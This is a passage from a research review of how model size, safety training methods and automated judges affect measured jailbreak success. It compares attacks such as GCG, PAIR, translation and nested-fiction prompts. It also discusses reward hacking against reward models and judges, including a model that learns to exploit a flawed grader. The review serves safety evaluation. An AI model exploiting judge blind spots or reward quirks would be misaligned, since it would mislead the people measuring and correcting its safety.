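The templates raised the rate of harmful answers by 59 percentage points for the smallest Qwen model and by 11 for the largest. These figures exaggerate the difference in the models' sensitivity to the templates, because the smallest model started from a higher rate. Odds give a fairer comparison. The smallest model's odds of a harmful answer rose about 18-fold, from 0.13 (0.118/0.882) to 2.4 (0.708/0.292), while the largest model's rose about eightfold. Across all 12 models, the templates multiplied the odds by between 6 and 18, and the average multiple was only slightly higher for small models.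 Much of the large models' advantage under attack was therefore already present in their answers to plain requests.

Some of the small models' answers that were counted as harmful may have been nonsense. Nearly a third of the smallest Qwen model's replies to the templates were neither a clear refusal nor a clear attempt to help. When Pal subtracted every such reply from the success rates, the small models other than Phi still averaged about 40%, compared with about 16% for the large ones.

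It's less clear that size caused the gap. Pal ran the small models locally in compressed form but used online services for the large ones, with different settings and possibly added filters. The large Llama model also belongs to a different generation from the small ones. Phi and Mixtral don't fit the trend, and *JailBound* (2026) reports that mid-sized models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma series were easier to attack than both smaller and larger ones. Pal also notes that *HarmBench* found no effect of size within model families between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The disadvantage is plausibly greatest for the very smallest models and for attacks that use fixed templates, and it may be slight or absent elsewhere.

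Comparisons between single models also depend heavily on chance. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same safety training to 1-billion-parameter models from 75 pretraining runs, three for each of 25 data mixtures. The three runs differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data. The mixture accounted for about half of the variation in how often the models failed to refuse jailbreaks, and chance differences between runs accounted for the other half, though the margins of error are wide. Of 91 attack templates, the one that worked best against one model was also the best against a model from another run on the same data in only 27% of pairs. A gap between one 3B model and one 7B model could therefore easily come from chance differences between their training runs.

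### What the same training achieves at different sizes

Smaller models seem to gain less from the same training examples. Chang and colleagues also applied their safety training, SFT followed by DPO, to models with 150 million and 300 million parameters. On average, the 150M models failed to refuse 78% of jailbreak prompts, the 300M models 70% and the 1B models 49%. Models seldom refuse anything before safety training, so the largest ones almost certainly learned the most. The comparison is well controlled, but it involves no RL and stops at 1 billion parameters.

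*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of sizes, from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters, but mainly tests classifiers. For example, a model might have to decide whether an email is spam, and an attack succeeds if an added string of tokens changes a correct label to a wrong one. Classifiers allow a fair comparison across sizes because even a tiny model can do the task, whereas a tiny chat model may be unable to give a harmful answer.

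Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On the spam task, the attack worked better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. The researchers then trained the models adversarially, in repeated rounds. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data.

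With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same level of robustness, but they used more computing power overall because each round required more computation. With enough rounds, the attack success rate fell below 5% at every size. Whether small models "gain less from the same training" therefore depends on whether "the same" means the same examples or the same computing power. Small models are at a disadvantage if a developer has few examples of attacks, but they may even be the better choice if the developer can easily generate more, since they need less computing power to reach the same robustness.

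The attacker can also use more computing power. At every model size, when the developer doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate by using less than twice as much as before. The attacker's advantage was smaller against larger models, but it remained.

Studies of refusal in chat models rarely vary size so systematically, but Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EASE*, did apply the same method to two sizes of one model. A larger reasoning model, the teacher, receives a harmful request and the relevant safety policy, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. A classifier, Llama Guard 3, removes any harmful answers, and the small model learns by SFT to imitate the rest without seeing the policy.

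After this stage, the small model reasons about nearly every prompt, which is slow on a phone. A second round of SFT trains it to reason selectively. The training examples include reasoning only for disguised requests that had fooled the original model. They show direct refusals of plain harmful requests and direct answers to ordinary tasks. After both stages, the 1.5B model reasoned through 80% of the attacks in WildJailbreak but fewer than 1% of plain harmful requests. On a test of common sense, its answers averaged 31 tokens, compared with 317 for a version that always reasoned.

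The researchers compared EASE with SFT on direct refusals and with deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason through a written safety policy before it answers. These are the attack success rates on WildJailbreak:

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 42.8% | 46.7% | 32.5% |
| Direct refusals | 23.3% | 18.5% | 12.7% |
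| Deliberative alignment | 11.7% | 11.2% | 11.1% |
| EASE | 6.9% | 5.4% | 3.4% |

Direct refusals cut the attack success rate by 46% on the smaller Qwen model and by 60% on the larger one. Deliberative alignment cut it by 73% and 76%, and EASE by 84% and 89%. The smaller model gained less each time, but the gap was much narrower when the training included reasoning. This is suggestive at best, because there were only two model sizes and one trained model for each result.

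EASE's lead over deliberative alignment on this benchmark isn't good evidence of how it handles new attacks, because its second stage used WildJailbreak's training prompts. On a collection of jailbreaks people had shared online, EASE did better on both 3B models but worse on the 1.5B model. Llama Guard 3 also judged the results, so its errors could have affected both the training and the scores. EASE largely preserved general abilities, but Shi and colleagues didn't test for over-refusal.

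Shi and colleagues found that the best teacher for the 1.5B model was a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. It did better than a 32B version and the full DeepSeek-R1, while a 7B teacher made too many mistakes. The researchers think small models struggle to imitate reasoning far beyond their own ability. If so, this is another reason to distrust the SFT comparison in the TARS experiment, where a 1.5B model imitated the full DeepSeek-R1.

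TARS gives the most encouraging result for very small models. Kim and colleagues report that their 1.5B model balanced safety and compliance better than 8B Llama models did. Some of those Llama models had circuit breakers, a defence that redirects a model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful text. This is good evidence that training can outweigh a fivefold difference in size. But the 8B models hadn't received TARS training, so the result doesn't show that a small model gains as much from it as a large one would. The extra computation that the TARS model uses for reasoning may also partly make up for its smaller number of parameters.

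### Does the protection carry over less far?

Howe and colleagues come closest to answering this, because they held the training method fixed and varied both model size and the attack. They trained classifiers against GCG strings appended to the prompt, then tested them with BEAST, which builds its string one token at a time. Models of every size became more robust to BEAST, roughly in proportion to their improvement against GCG, and the larger models had no special advantage.

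When Howe and colleagues trained models on random strings and tested them with GCG, the attack's success rate against small models fell from over 95% to under 75%, while large models improved little. The researchers suspect that simple defences are enough to lower a very high success rate, and that large models, which start with a lower rate, need more sophisticated defences to improve.

Larger models applied their training better when the attack string moved, but only when the change was modest. With GCG strings inserted 90% of the way through the prompt, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. With strings at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. This is weak evidence that size would help with refusal, since moving a string of nonsense within an email is very different from hiding a harmful request in a story.

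In a small test with RL, Liu and colleagues used self-play to train 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 in the same way. The smaller model gained more against one attack and less against the other. PAIR's success rate fell by half on the 3B model and by 39% on the 7B model, while AutoDAN's fell by 13% on the 3B model and by 39% on the 7B model. It is plausible that safety training carries over less to new attacks in small models, but there is little direct evidence of this for RL.

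### The scorer has a size too

A small model can learn from a large reward model. RL uses the reward model only during training, so a developer training a 1.5B model for a phone can use a reward model of any size they can afford.

The size of the reward model, which scores answers during training, matters because it can affect reward hacking. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained language models by RL against one reward model and checked the answers with the other. If the first score keeps rising while the second lags behind, the language model is learning to exploit quirks of the first reward model instead of giving better answers. Larger reward models were more robust to this problem, and it grew worse as training went on.

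In the experiments on small models described so far, the scorer was often at least as large as the model in training. Jia and colleagues scored the answers of 7B and 8B models with an 8B reward model, and TARS used OpenAI's moderation classifier. A developer on a small budget might use both a small model and a small scorer. If the resulting model turned out unsafe, it would be hard to tell whether the model had learned too little or the scorer had rewarded the wrong answers. To separate these causes, researchers could train a small and a large model, each with a small and a large scorer, and test all four combinations on the same held-out attacks.

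### Evidence from larger models

Some of the most optimistic evidence that RL generalises comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's ordinary RL data with invented conversations from 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering. The reward for these conversations favoured 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about harm. A comparison model received the same amount of RL on ordinary data alone. OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of either model.

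The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 tests of deception, reward hacking, health advice and related behaviour, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on 3. In another run, the researchers used only health conversations, and the model still improved on tests of deception and of cheating at programming tasks. When they kept the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model improved significantly on none of ten representative tests, compared with seven when they rewarded the traits. The benefit therefore seems to come from rewarding the traits, not just from the new prompts.

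Refusals explain only part of the gain. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. Among questions that both models answered, the model trained on the traits still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests.

The evidence on attacks is more limited. Jagadeesh and colleagues began each conversation with an instruction to play a harmful medical adviser. This lowered the comparison model's average score on health and mental-health tests by 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, and the other model's by 0.12. The result is useful, but a fixed instruction is a much weaker test than an adaptive attack.

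A model with 1.5 billion parameters may not benefit in the same way. Training on health conversations can improve honesty in programming only if both draw on some general tendency in the model, and a small model's habits may be more separate from one another. The closest comparison is the safe-role training by Pang and colleagues, which used supervised fine-tuning. The 2B model became harder to jailbreak and a 3B model became easier, so size alone doesn't explain the mixed results.

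Deliberative alignment has better evidence for both large and small models. When OpenAI introduced it in 2024, Melody Guan and colleagues trained versions of a large reasoning model on safety data that contained only English and no encoded text. These versions followed the safety policy on jailbreaks in other languages and in encodings about as well as models trained on such examples. Shi and colleagues found that the method also beat direct refusals on models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. However, they describe only SFT and didn't repeat the tests with held-out languages and encodings. Those tests could be much harder for a small model, since Llama-3.1-8B seldom refused Arabic requests written in Latin letters.

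## How far can a judge's mistakes distort the result?

Nearly all the attack success rates in these experiments come from automated judges, which often disagree. The past-tense attack on Llama-3 8B succeeded 27% of the time when GPT-4 was the judge and 9% when Llama-3 70B was. This makes it hard to compare studies that use different judges. A more serious problem can arise within one study if training changes how a model writes. The judge may then miss more harm after training than before, making the model look safer than it is.

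### What each kind of judge counts

The simplest judge is keyword matching, which searches an answer for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. It takes little compute and always gives the same verdict on the same answer, but it doesn't measure harm. It counts gibberish as a successful attack, and it counts a full set of dangerous instructions as a refusal if they open with an apology.

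A trained classifier is a model fine-tuned on labelled examples. HarmBench's classifier, a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, checks whether an answer is an instance of a particular harmful behaviour. Llama Guard and WildGuard, which also serve as moderation tools, check more generally whether an answer is unsafe. An answer can be unsafe without giving the attacker what they asked for, so these classifiers may disagree even if they all work as intended.

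A prompted language model follows written grading instructions, and its verdicts depend heavily on them. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes several versions. Under JailbreakBench's instructions, the model gives a single overall verdict. Under StrongREJECT's, it assesses refusal, specificity and convincingness separately. JADES, another judge, splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the answer deals with each one.

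Human labels usually serve as the reference for identifying a judge's mistakes, but they depend on how the labellers define harm. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, labellers rated answers from 1 to 5 and counted 3 or above as harmful. They judged whether the model was complying, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. A labeller who considered only practical danger would have labelled some of those answers safe.

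### Three judges, one set of attacks

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, and applied three judges to the results. One matched keywords. Another was a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The last was Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's instructions. These are the success rates for six of the attacks, out of 150 combinations of request and model:

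| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | StrongREJECT-style judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation was the most effective of the eight attacks according to the keywords and the classifier, but the least effective according to the StrongREJECT-style judge. The disagreement is probably due to answers that just translated the request back into English, which contain no refusal but don't help the attacker. The researchers read Vicuna's 50 final answers and found that 31 were of this kind.

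The StrongREJECT-style judge found 56 successes for DeepInception where the classifier found none, so it is not always the strictest judge. The classifier may have missed harm in fictional answers, or the StrongREJECT-style judge may have scored them too highly. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels to show which was right, and nobody had checked Qwen3-30B's accuracy as a judge. Qwen3-30B also wrote the PAP prompts and guided PAIR's search, so its verdicts may have favoured those attacks. PAP's success rate on Vicuna was 100% according to Qwen3-30B and 18% according to the classifier.

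The choice of judge could determine which weakness a developer fixes first. A developer who relied on the keyword results would start with translation, where these models were mostly failing to answer at all.

### How errors change the observed rate

Two numbers describe a judge that gives yes-or-no labels. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it labels harmful, and its false-positive rate is the share of safe answers that it labels harmful. Suppose that a model gives 1,000 answers under attack and 300 are harmful. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 270 of the harmful answers and 35 of the 700 safe ones. It therefore reports an attack success rate of 30.5%, which is very close to the truth. In general,

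observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Now suppose the developer trains the model and it still gives 300 harmful answers, but in a different style, perhaps adding warnings or presenting the same information as a story. If the new style cuts the judge's sensitivity to 0.5, the judge flags 150 of the harmful answers and the same 35 safe ones. The observed rate falls from 30.5% to 18.5%. A paper could report that training had reduced successful attacks by 39%, when training had only made them harder for the judge to detect.

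If the error rates are known, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Before training, this gives (0.305 − 0.05)/(0.9 − 0.05) = 0.30, and after training (0.185 − 0.05)/(0.5 − 0.05) = 0.30. The correction works only if each calculation uses the right sensitivity. A researcher who measured the judge's errors once, before training, and used 0.9 both times would get 15.9% for the trained model. The false improvement would be 14 percentage points, larger than the 12 points in the uncorrected figures.

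*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can happen with real judges, using answers to biology questions. For one judge, sensitivity minus the false-positive rate was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. When Fiedler applied a single set of error rates to both models, the corrected scores ranked the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence. The correction formula divides by sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, so a mismatch in error rates causes more bias when the judge is weak.

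Even a proper correction adds uncertainty, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a confidence interval that allows for this. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the margin of error is

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)²f(1 − f)/m₀ + t²q(1 − q)/m₁] / (q − f)

Here p is the observed rate among n answers, t is the corrected rate, q is the judge's sensitivity and f is its false-positive rate. To estimate the judge's errors, people have labelled m₁ harmful and m₀ safe answers. Suppose the 18.5% in the example came from 400 answers, and people had labelled 50 harmful and 100 safe ones. The corrected estimate would be 30%, give or take 14 points. The usual calculation, which ignores the judge's errors, would give 18.5%, give or take 4 points. This narrower interval excludes the true value.

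When the true rate of harmful answers is 30%, people need to check about 170 randomly chosen answers to find 50 harmful ones. At 3%, they need to check about 1,700. The check takes the most work when a model seems safest, which is also when a few missed answers would matter most. If the judge flags nothing, the correction fails altogether. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examined automated judges of customer-transaction agents, concludes that a judge's rate of zero doesn't limit how high the true rate could be unless people have also checked the answers.

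### Harm that judges miss

The fall in sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.5 was a made-up example, but *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) measured falls of up to 0.24 when only the style of the answers changed. The researchers had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 safe answers, already labelled by people, in other styles while keeping the meaning. A human annotator who relabelled the storytelling versions agreed with every original label, but the automated judges were less consistent. The last two columns below apply the formula to the judges' measured error rates, assuming that 30% of answers are harmful.

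| Judge | Harm missed, original | Harm missed, storytelling | Rate it would report, original | Rate it would report, storytelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 41.8% | 29.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 22.0% | 11.8% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 37.8% | 30.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 37.2% | 42.0% |

A switch to storytelling would lower the success rate measured with the HarmBench classifier by almost 13 points and raise the one measured with Llama Guard 3 by about 5, even though the answers would be equally harmful. Turning the answers into bullet points, by contrast, slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges. With only 50 harmful answers, each one counts for 2 percentage points, so the small differences in the table mean little. The rise in the HarmBench classifier's misses from 6 answers to 18 is much harder to attribute to chance.

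These errors could affect the result of the TARS experiment, which used HarmBench's classifier. PAIR's attacks tend to use fiction, so some of the harmful answers they obtained may have been stories, the style in which this classifier missed the most harm. TARS's lead over imitation would survive if the classifier missed the same share of harm in both models' answers, but nobody has checked. The correction formula can't settle the question either, because the observed success rate against TARS was about 6%, below the 14% false-positive rate that Eiras and colleagues measured for storytelling, and the corrected rate would be negative. The safe answers in their study were probably harder to judge than a typical refusal, so error rates from one collection of answers don't automatically apply to another.

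A single added sentence can also change a verdict. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on 300 harmful answers, adding short passages of reassuring or cautious text to answers that were otherwise unchanged. The most effective addition changed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Stricter instructions to grade only the harmful content reduced GPT-4o-mini's figure to 1.7%, so much of the weakness lay in the grading prompt, which is easy to fix. Safety training often teaches a model to sound cautious, so a judge that is swayed by cautious wording is poorly suited to comparing a model before and after training.

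A judge can also err mostly in one direction on ordinary answers. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two annotators labelled 100 answers that GPT-4o-mini had classified as unsafe and 100 that it had classified as safe, without knowing which were which. They disagreed with the judge on 14 answers, 13 of which were harmful answers it had classified as safe. The paper describes its harm rates as mild underestimates, but the size of the error depends on how many answers the judge classifies as safe. If the judge classifies 20% of a model's answers as unsafe, and its error rates are the same as in this sample, the true harm rate is 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.13, or about 30%. The paper also argues that such errors make its comparison between training methods conservative, which follows only if the judge misses a similar share of harmful answers under each method.

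Some judges err in the opposite direction. Chang and colleagues compared WildGuard's labels with human ones and found that it often labelled refusals as compliance but seldom labelled compliance as refusal, which would make a model look less safe than it is.

### Harmless answers counted as successes

*A Coin Flip for Safety* claims that judges do little better than guessing under attack. The researchers put 100 HarmBench requests to four models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and two others with 27 and 32 billion parameters. They made some requests directly and also used four attacks: PAIR, GCG, a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores in its search, and best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 versions of a prompt with small random changes. A StrongREJECT classifier then flagged answers as harmful, and people labelled only the flagged answers.

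The paper gives the number of labels as 6,642 in some places and 6,442 in another. The larger number is probably right, because the researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and paid others to label 4,272, which makes 6,642. The paper also describes 1,437 answers as harmful ("78%") and 5,205 as harmless ("22%"). The percentages are swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The counts look right, because the paper also says that higher harm ratings were rarer. If so, people considered nearly four-fifths of the flagged answers harmless.

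The researchers tested four other judges on these answers: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. Their average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a caption. Guessing would give 50% on a balanced set. Even when the judges agreed almost unanimously on a label, people sometimes rejected it. Answers from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge.

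But these cases were unusually hard, because one judge had already marked every harmless answer in the set as harmful, and the set excluded the many plain refusals that any judge would recognise. An accuracy of 57% on this set therefore doesn't mean that judges get 43% of all answers wrong. The set also leaves out any harmful answer that the StrongREJECT classifier rated as safe, because nobody labelled those. The audit is good evidence that false positives inflate attack success rates, but it can't show how often a model is called safe because a judge missed harmful answers.

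The paper's correction has the same limit. It multiplies the observed rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. In the worked example, the judge flagged 185 answers after training, of which 150 were harmful. Its precision was 81%, so the correction would lower the measured rate from 18.5% to 15%, further from the true rate of 30%. Correcting for precision is reasonable when the concern is that an attack is weaker than it looks. In a test of a defence, it can make the model look safer than it is, because it removes the harmless answers the judge flagged but doesn't add the harmful ones it missed.

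False positives distort the result most when an attack gets many tries. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, independently each time, an attack that obtains 50 safe answers per request will appear to succeed on 39.5% of requests. This helps explain why best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks compared on Gemma-3-1B before the precision correction and the lowest after it.

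Judges performed better in Mu's comparison, which used less filtered data. It tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers, using the same underlying language model for the five that needed one. One set contains 330 answers from GPT-4o mini to eight kinds of attack, with explicit refusals removed, and people labelled 73 of them harmful. The counts below are calculated from the accuracy and other summary figures that Mu reports.

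| Judge | Harmful answers missed (of 73) | Safe answers flagged (of 257) | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (reference) | – | – | 22.1% |
| JADES | 6 | 10 | 23.3% |
| StrongREJECT instructions | 8 | 15 | 24.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 18 | 30 | 25.8% |

The JailbreakBench judge missed a quarter of the harmful answers, but it also marked some harmless answers as harmful. These errors largely cancelled out, so its overall rate was less than 4 points too high. A judge that gets the overall rate about right may still be unreliable. How much the errors cancel also depends on the true rate. If training cut that rate to 5% and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the judge would report 14.9%, and a real reduction of 77% would look like one of 42%. Judge errors can also make progress appear where there was none.

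JADES was the most accurate judge on both sets, including the one its creators did not build, and the StrongREJECT instructions came second. All the answers were in English, though, and the 330 came from a single model.

Large testing programmes also have to choose which error to tolerate. The judges behind *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) pass 16.4% of hazardous answers as safe and flag 37.9% of safe ones. Its developers accepted many false alarms to miss less harm. They warn against reading its absolute rates as precise, and instead grade each system against a fixed reference. The judges in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the security group FAR.AI, missed more harm but raised far fewer false alarms. In a check against 600 human labels, they missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and had a false-positive rate of 2.3%. By the formula, if 10%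 of answers were harmful, the first set of judges would flag 42.5% of all answers and the second 9.7%.

### When one scorer both trains and tests

A judge's errors are harder to detect if the same scorer also guided the training. CHASE, the experiment that trained Llama-3.1-8B on an attacker's rewrites, used StrongREJECT's criteria to calculate most of the attacker's reward, to choose which of the defender's answers were good enough refusals to imitate, and to produce the main test score.

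Suppose the judge, applying these criteria, missed harm in some style of answer. Attacks that produced such answers would bring the attacker little reward, so training would steer it towards other attacks and the defender would get less practice against these. If the judge mistook the answers for refusals, the defender might even learn to give them. The final test would then give these answers a score of zero, so every stage would look successful and the results would not reveal the missed harm.

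Markasserithodi and colleagues partly checked their results with an outside judge, JailbreakBench's official one, which is based on Llama-3 70B. They used it for plain requests and for attacks that other people had prepared, but not for the live attacks behind their headline result. They also compared one of their automated scores with three co-authors' ratings of 100 answers and found a correlation of 0.84, but that score measured whether an answer served the attacker's original intent and wasn't the one used in the test. They acknowledge that no people labelled the test answers. Their comparison between two sets of training attacks is more reliable, because they scored both defenders by the same criteria and a shared bias would partly cancel out.

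The best evidence on how much a judge's mistakes matter comes from *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026), which trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by GRPO. The rewards came from Jev, a commercial safety judge that outputs a probability of harm. Before training, the researchers tested Jev on 267 answers that people had labelled harmful. It confidently passed 30 of them (11%) and raised no confident false alarms. During training, they used two other judges, which had no influence on the reward, to track what happened to this blind spot.

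When the reward was one minus Jev's probability of harm, the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 runs, clearly in seven, according to the main tracking judge. But it usually fell more slowly than the harm Jev detected, so Jev missed a growing share of what remained. This may distort the result only modestly. Suppose a judge detects 270 of 300 harmful answers, and training removes 90% of those and half of the 30 it misses. The judge now detects 27 of the remaining 42, so its sensitivity has dropped from 90% to 64%. It measures a 90% reduction in harm when the real reduction is 86%.

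Turning Jev's probability into a reward of 1 or 0, with the cut-off at 0.5, increased the amount of confidently passed harm in both runs on Llama. A plausible reason is that an answer just below the cut-off received the same reward as a completely safe one, so training did not push the model to make such answers safer.

A model can also exploit only the errors it comes across. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes GRPO runs on mathematics with a judge built to accept one kind of wrong answer. A model that already gave such answers began to exploit the judge at step 150, after the judge had rewarded about 300 of them. Another model produced only five in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the judge. A shared scorer is therefore a reason to check a result but doesn't prove it false.

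Using a different judge for the final test helps less than one might expect, because judges tend to miss the same things. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the 30 harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed, but would have missed only about three if the two judges' errors were independent. Towards the end of training, people found 10 harmful answers among those that Jev had confidently passed. Lee, Moon and colleagues tried language models, including frontier models, as judges, and none caught more than one of the 10.

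Rescoring saved answers with several judges shows how much the result depends on the choice of judge. *REFLECTOR* (2026), which trains models against indirect jailbreaks, does this. Its model withstood 96.8% of direct jailbreaks when GPT-OSS-120B judged the answers and 99.1% when Llama-3.1-8B did. The share of attacks that succeeded was therefore 3.2% with the first judge and 0.9% with the second, a difference of about 3.6 times. To find harm that all the judges miss, people have to read a random sample of the answers judged safe, from both the original model and the trained one, without knowing which model wrote them.

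## What happens when answers are cut short?

Even a perfect judge can label only the text it receives, which may be incomplete. Researchers usually limit how many tokens a model may write, because long answers take time and computing power. The software stops the model at that limit, even if the answer is unfinished. The outcome of the attack is then unknown, but judges often label the unfinished answer anyway, which can bias the result in either direction.

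| What runs out of tokens | What goes missing | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | Harmful details that would have come later | The model looks safer |
| The answer | A refusal that would have come later | The model looks less safe |
| The reasoning | The whole final answer | Safer if the judge treats a blank as safe; either way if it reads the reasoning |
| The context | Part of a long attack, or room to answer it | The model looks safer |
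| The judge | The verdict | Depends on how the software records a blank |

### How many tokens does an answer need?

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) reported in *HarmBench* that changing the number of tokens a model generated could change an attack's success rate by up to 30%. Earlier papers had used different lengths, so their results weren't comparable. HarmBench fixed the length at 512 tokens.

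That 30% applied to keyword matching, where a short limit would tend to make attacks look more successful because a longer answer has more room for a stock refusal phrase. With HarmBench's own classifier, a short limit is more likely to make attacks look less successful. Its rules exclude vague or very short examples of the harmful behaviour, so if the model agrees to help and its answer is then cut off, the attack counts as a failure. A clear attempt counts as a success even if it contains errors, so the model doesn't have to finish every step.

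A limit of 512 tokens may be enough for a model that answers immediately, but it can be too short for one that reasons first. On requests for advice that a chatbot may be unqualified to give, the TARS model averaged 457 tokens of reasoning and 609 tokens of answer. A typical response of this kind would be cut off about 55 tokens into the answer. On hate speech requests, its reasoning and answer together averaged 455 tokens, which is within the limit.

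Studies still don't share a standard limit on answer length. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) assume 500 tokens per answer by default when they estimate the cost of attacks, and complain that papers often don't report their settings clearly. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a study of safety training for reasoning models, allows 32,768 tokens on mathematics and science tests, 64 times HarmBench's limit.

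Results from mathematics tests suggest that cutting answers short could greatly affect small models' scores. In *CleanScore* (2026), a limit of 320 tokens cut off 40.7% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers, and the model scored 47.5%. With a limit of 768 tokens, it finished every answer and scored 69.5%. The researchers also changed the software that read the answers, so the longer limit may not explain the whole gain. A missing answer counts against the model in a mathematics test but usually counts in its favour in a safety test.

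### An audit of unfinished answers

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, checked how truncation affected dynamic boundary evaluation, their method of testing models on prompts that they pass about half the time. They examined nine models on four tasks: refusing harmful requests, avoiding over-refusal, following constraints such as a word count, and resisting pressure to agree with false claims. For each model and task, they calculated

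truncation measure = share of answers cut off × |pass rate of cut-off answers − pass rate of finished answers|

The researchers flagged any shift of 0.04 or more, because they considered smaller shifts within the noise of their difficulty estimates. Only 1 of the 36 combinations reached that threshold. In a second group of five models, 3 of 20 combinations did.

| Model | Task | Answers cut off | Pass-rate gap | Measure |
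|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Refusing harmful requests | 22.9% | −44 points | 0.10 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Refusing harmful requests | 12.0% | −40 points | 0.048 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Following constraints | 48.5% | −45 points | 0.218 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | Following constraints | 22.0% | −42 points | 0.092 |

A longer limit wouldn't necessarily help the first model, which tended to get stuck writing stacked accent marks when attacked, but it did help elsewhere. The number of flagged results in the second group fell from eight to three after the researchers raised the limits for two reasoning models, corrected one judge and reran one task. On the test with false claims, the share of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's answers that were cut off fell from 95.7% to 8.1% when the limit rose to about 24,000 tokens.

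On harmful requests, cut-off answers passed less often than finished ones in 13 of the 14 models. The exception, phi-4, had almost no cut-off answers. This is probably because refusals are short, so most answers that reach the limit are attempts to help. But the direction changes across the four tasks, so no single correction would work for all of them. Falcon-H1R-7B's cut-off answers passed less often on harmful requests (by 28 points) and constraints (42 points), but more often on over-refusal (49 points) and false claims (22 points).

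The distortion can be larger than the measure that Wang, Yu and Zhang describe as its conservative upper limit. The share of answers cut off multiplied by the gap is the difference between the overall pass rate and the pass rate of finished answers. Suppose that 30% of answers are cut off, and that the judge labels 90% of both the finished and the unfinished ones safe. The gap and the measure are then both zero, yet 27% of all the answers have a "safe" label that might have changed if the model had continued. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored only 0.017 on harmful requests although 14% of its answers were cut off. The measure is useful for finding large problems, but a low value doesn't rule them out.

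### Reasoning that never reaches an answer

When Kim and colleagues attacked the TARS model with GCG, only 68.65% of its outputs contained the marker that closes the reasoning. When the marker was missing, the judge read the whole output instead of just the final answer. It labelled as safe 92.79% of the outputs with the marker and 83.82% of those without it, so about 26% of all outputs lacked the marker and were labelled safe.

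A missing marker doesn't always mean that the model ran out of tokens. In some unclosed outputs, the model began to comply and then switched to a refusal, which can reasonably be called safe. In others, the model never finished reasoning and didn't address the harmful content. These are safe in the narrow sense that the attacker got nothing harmful from that text, but this doesn't show that the model recognised the harm or would have refused if it had reached an answer.

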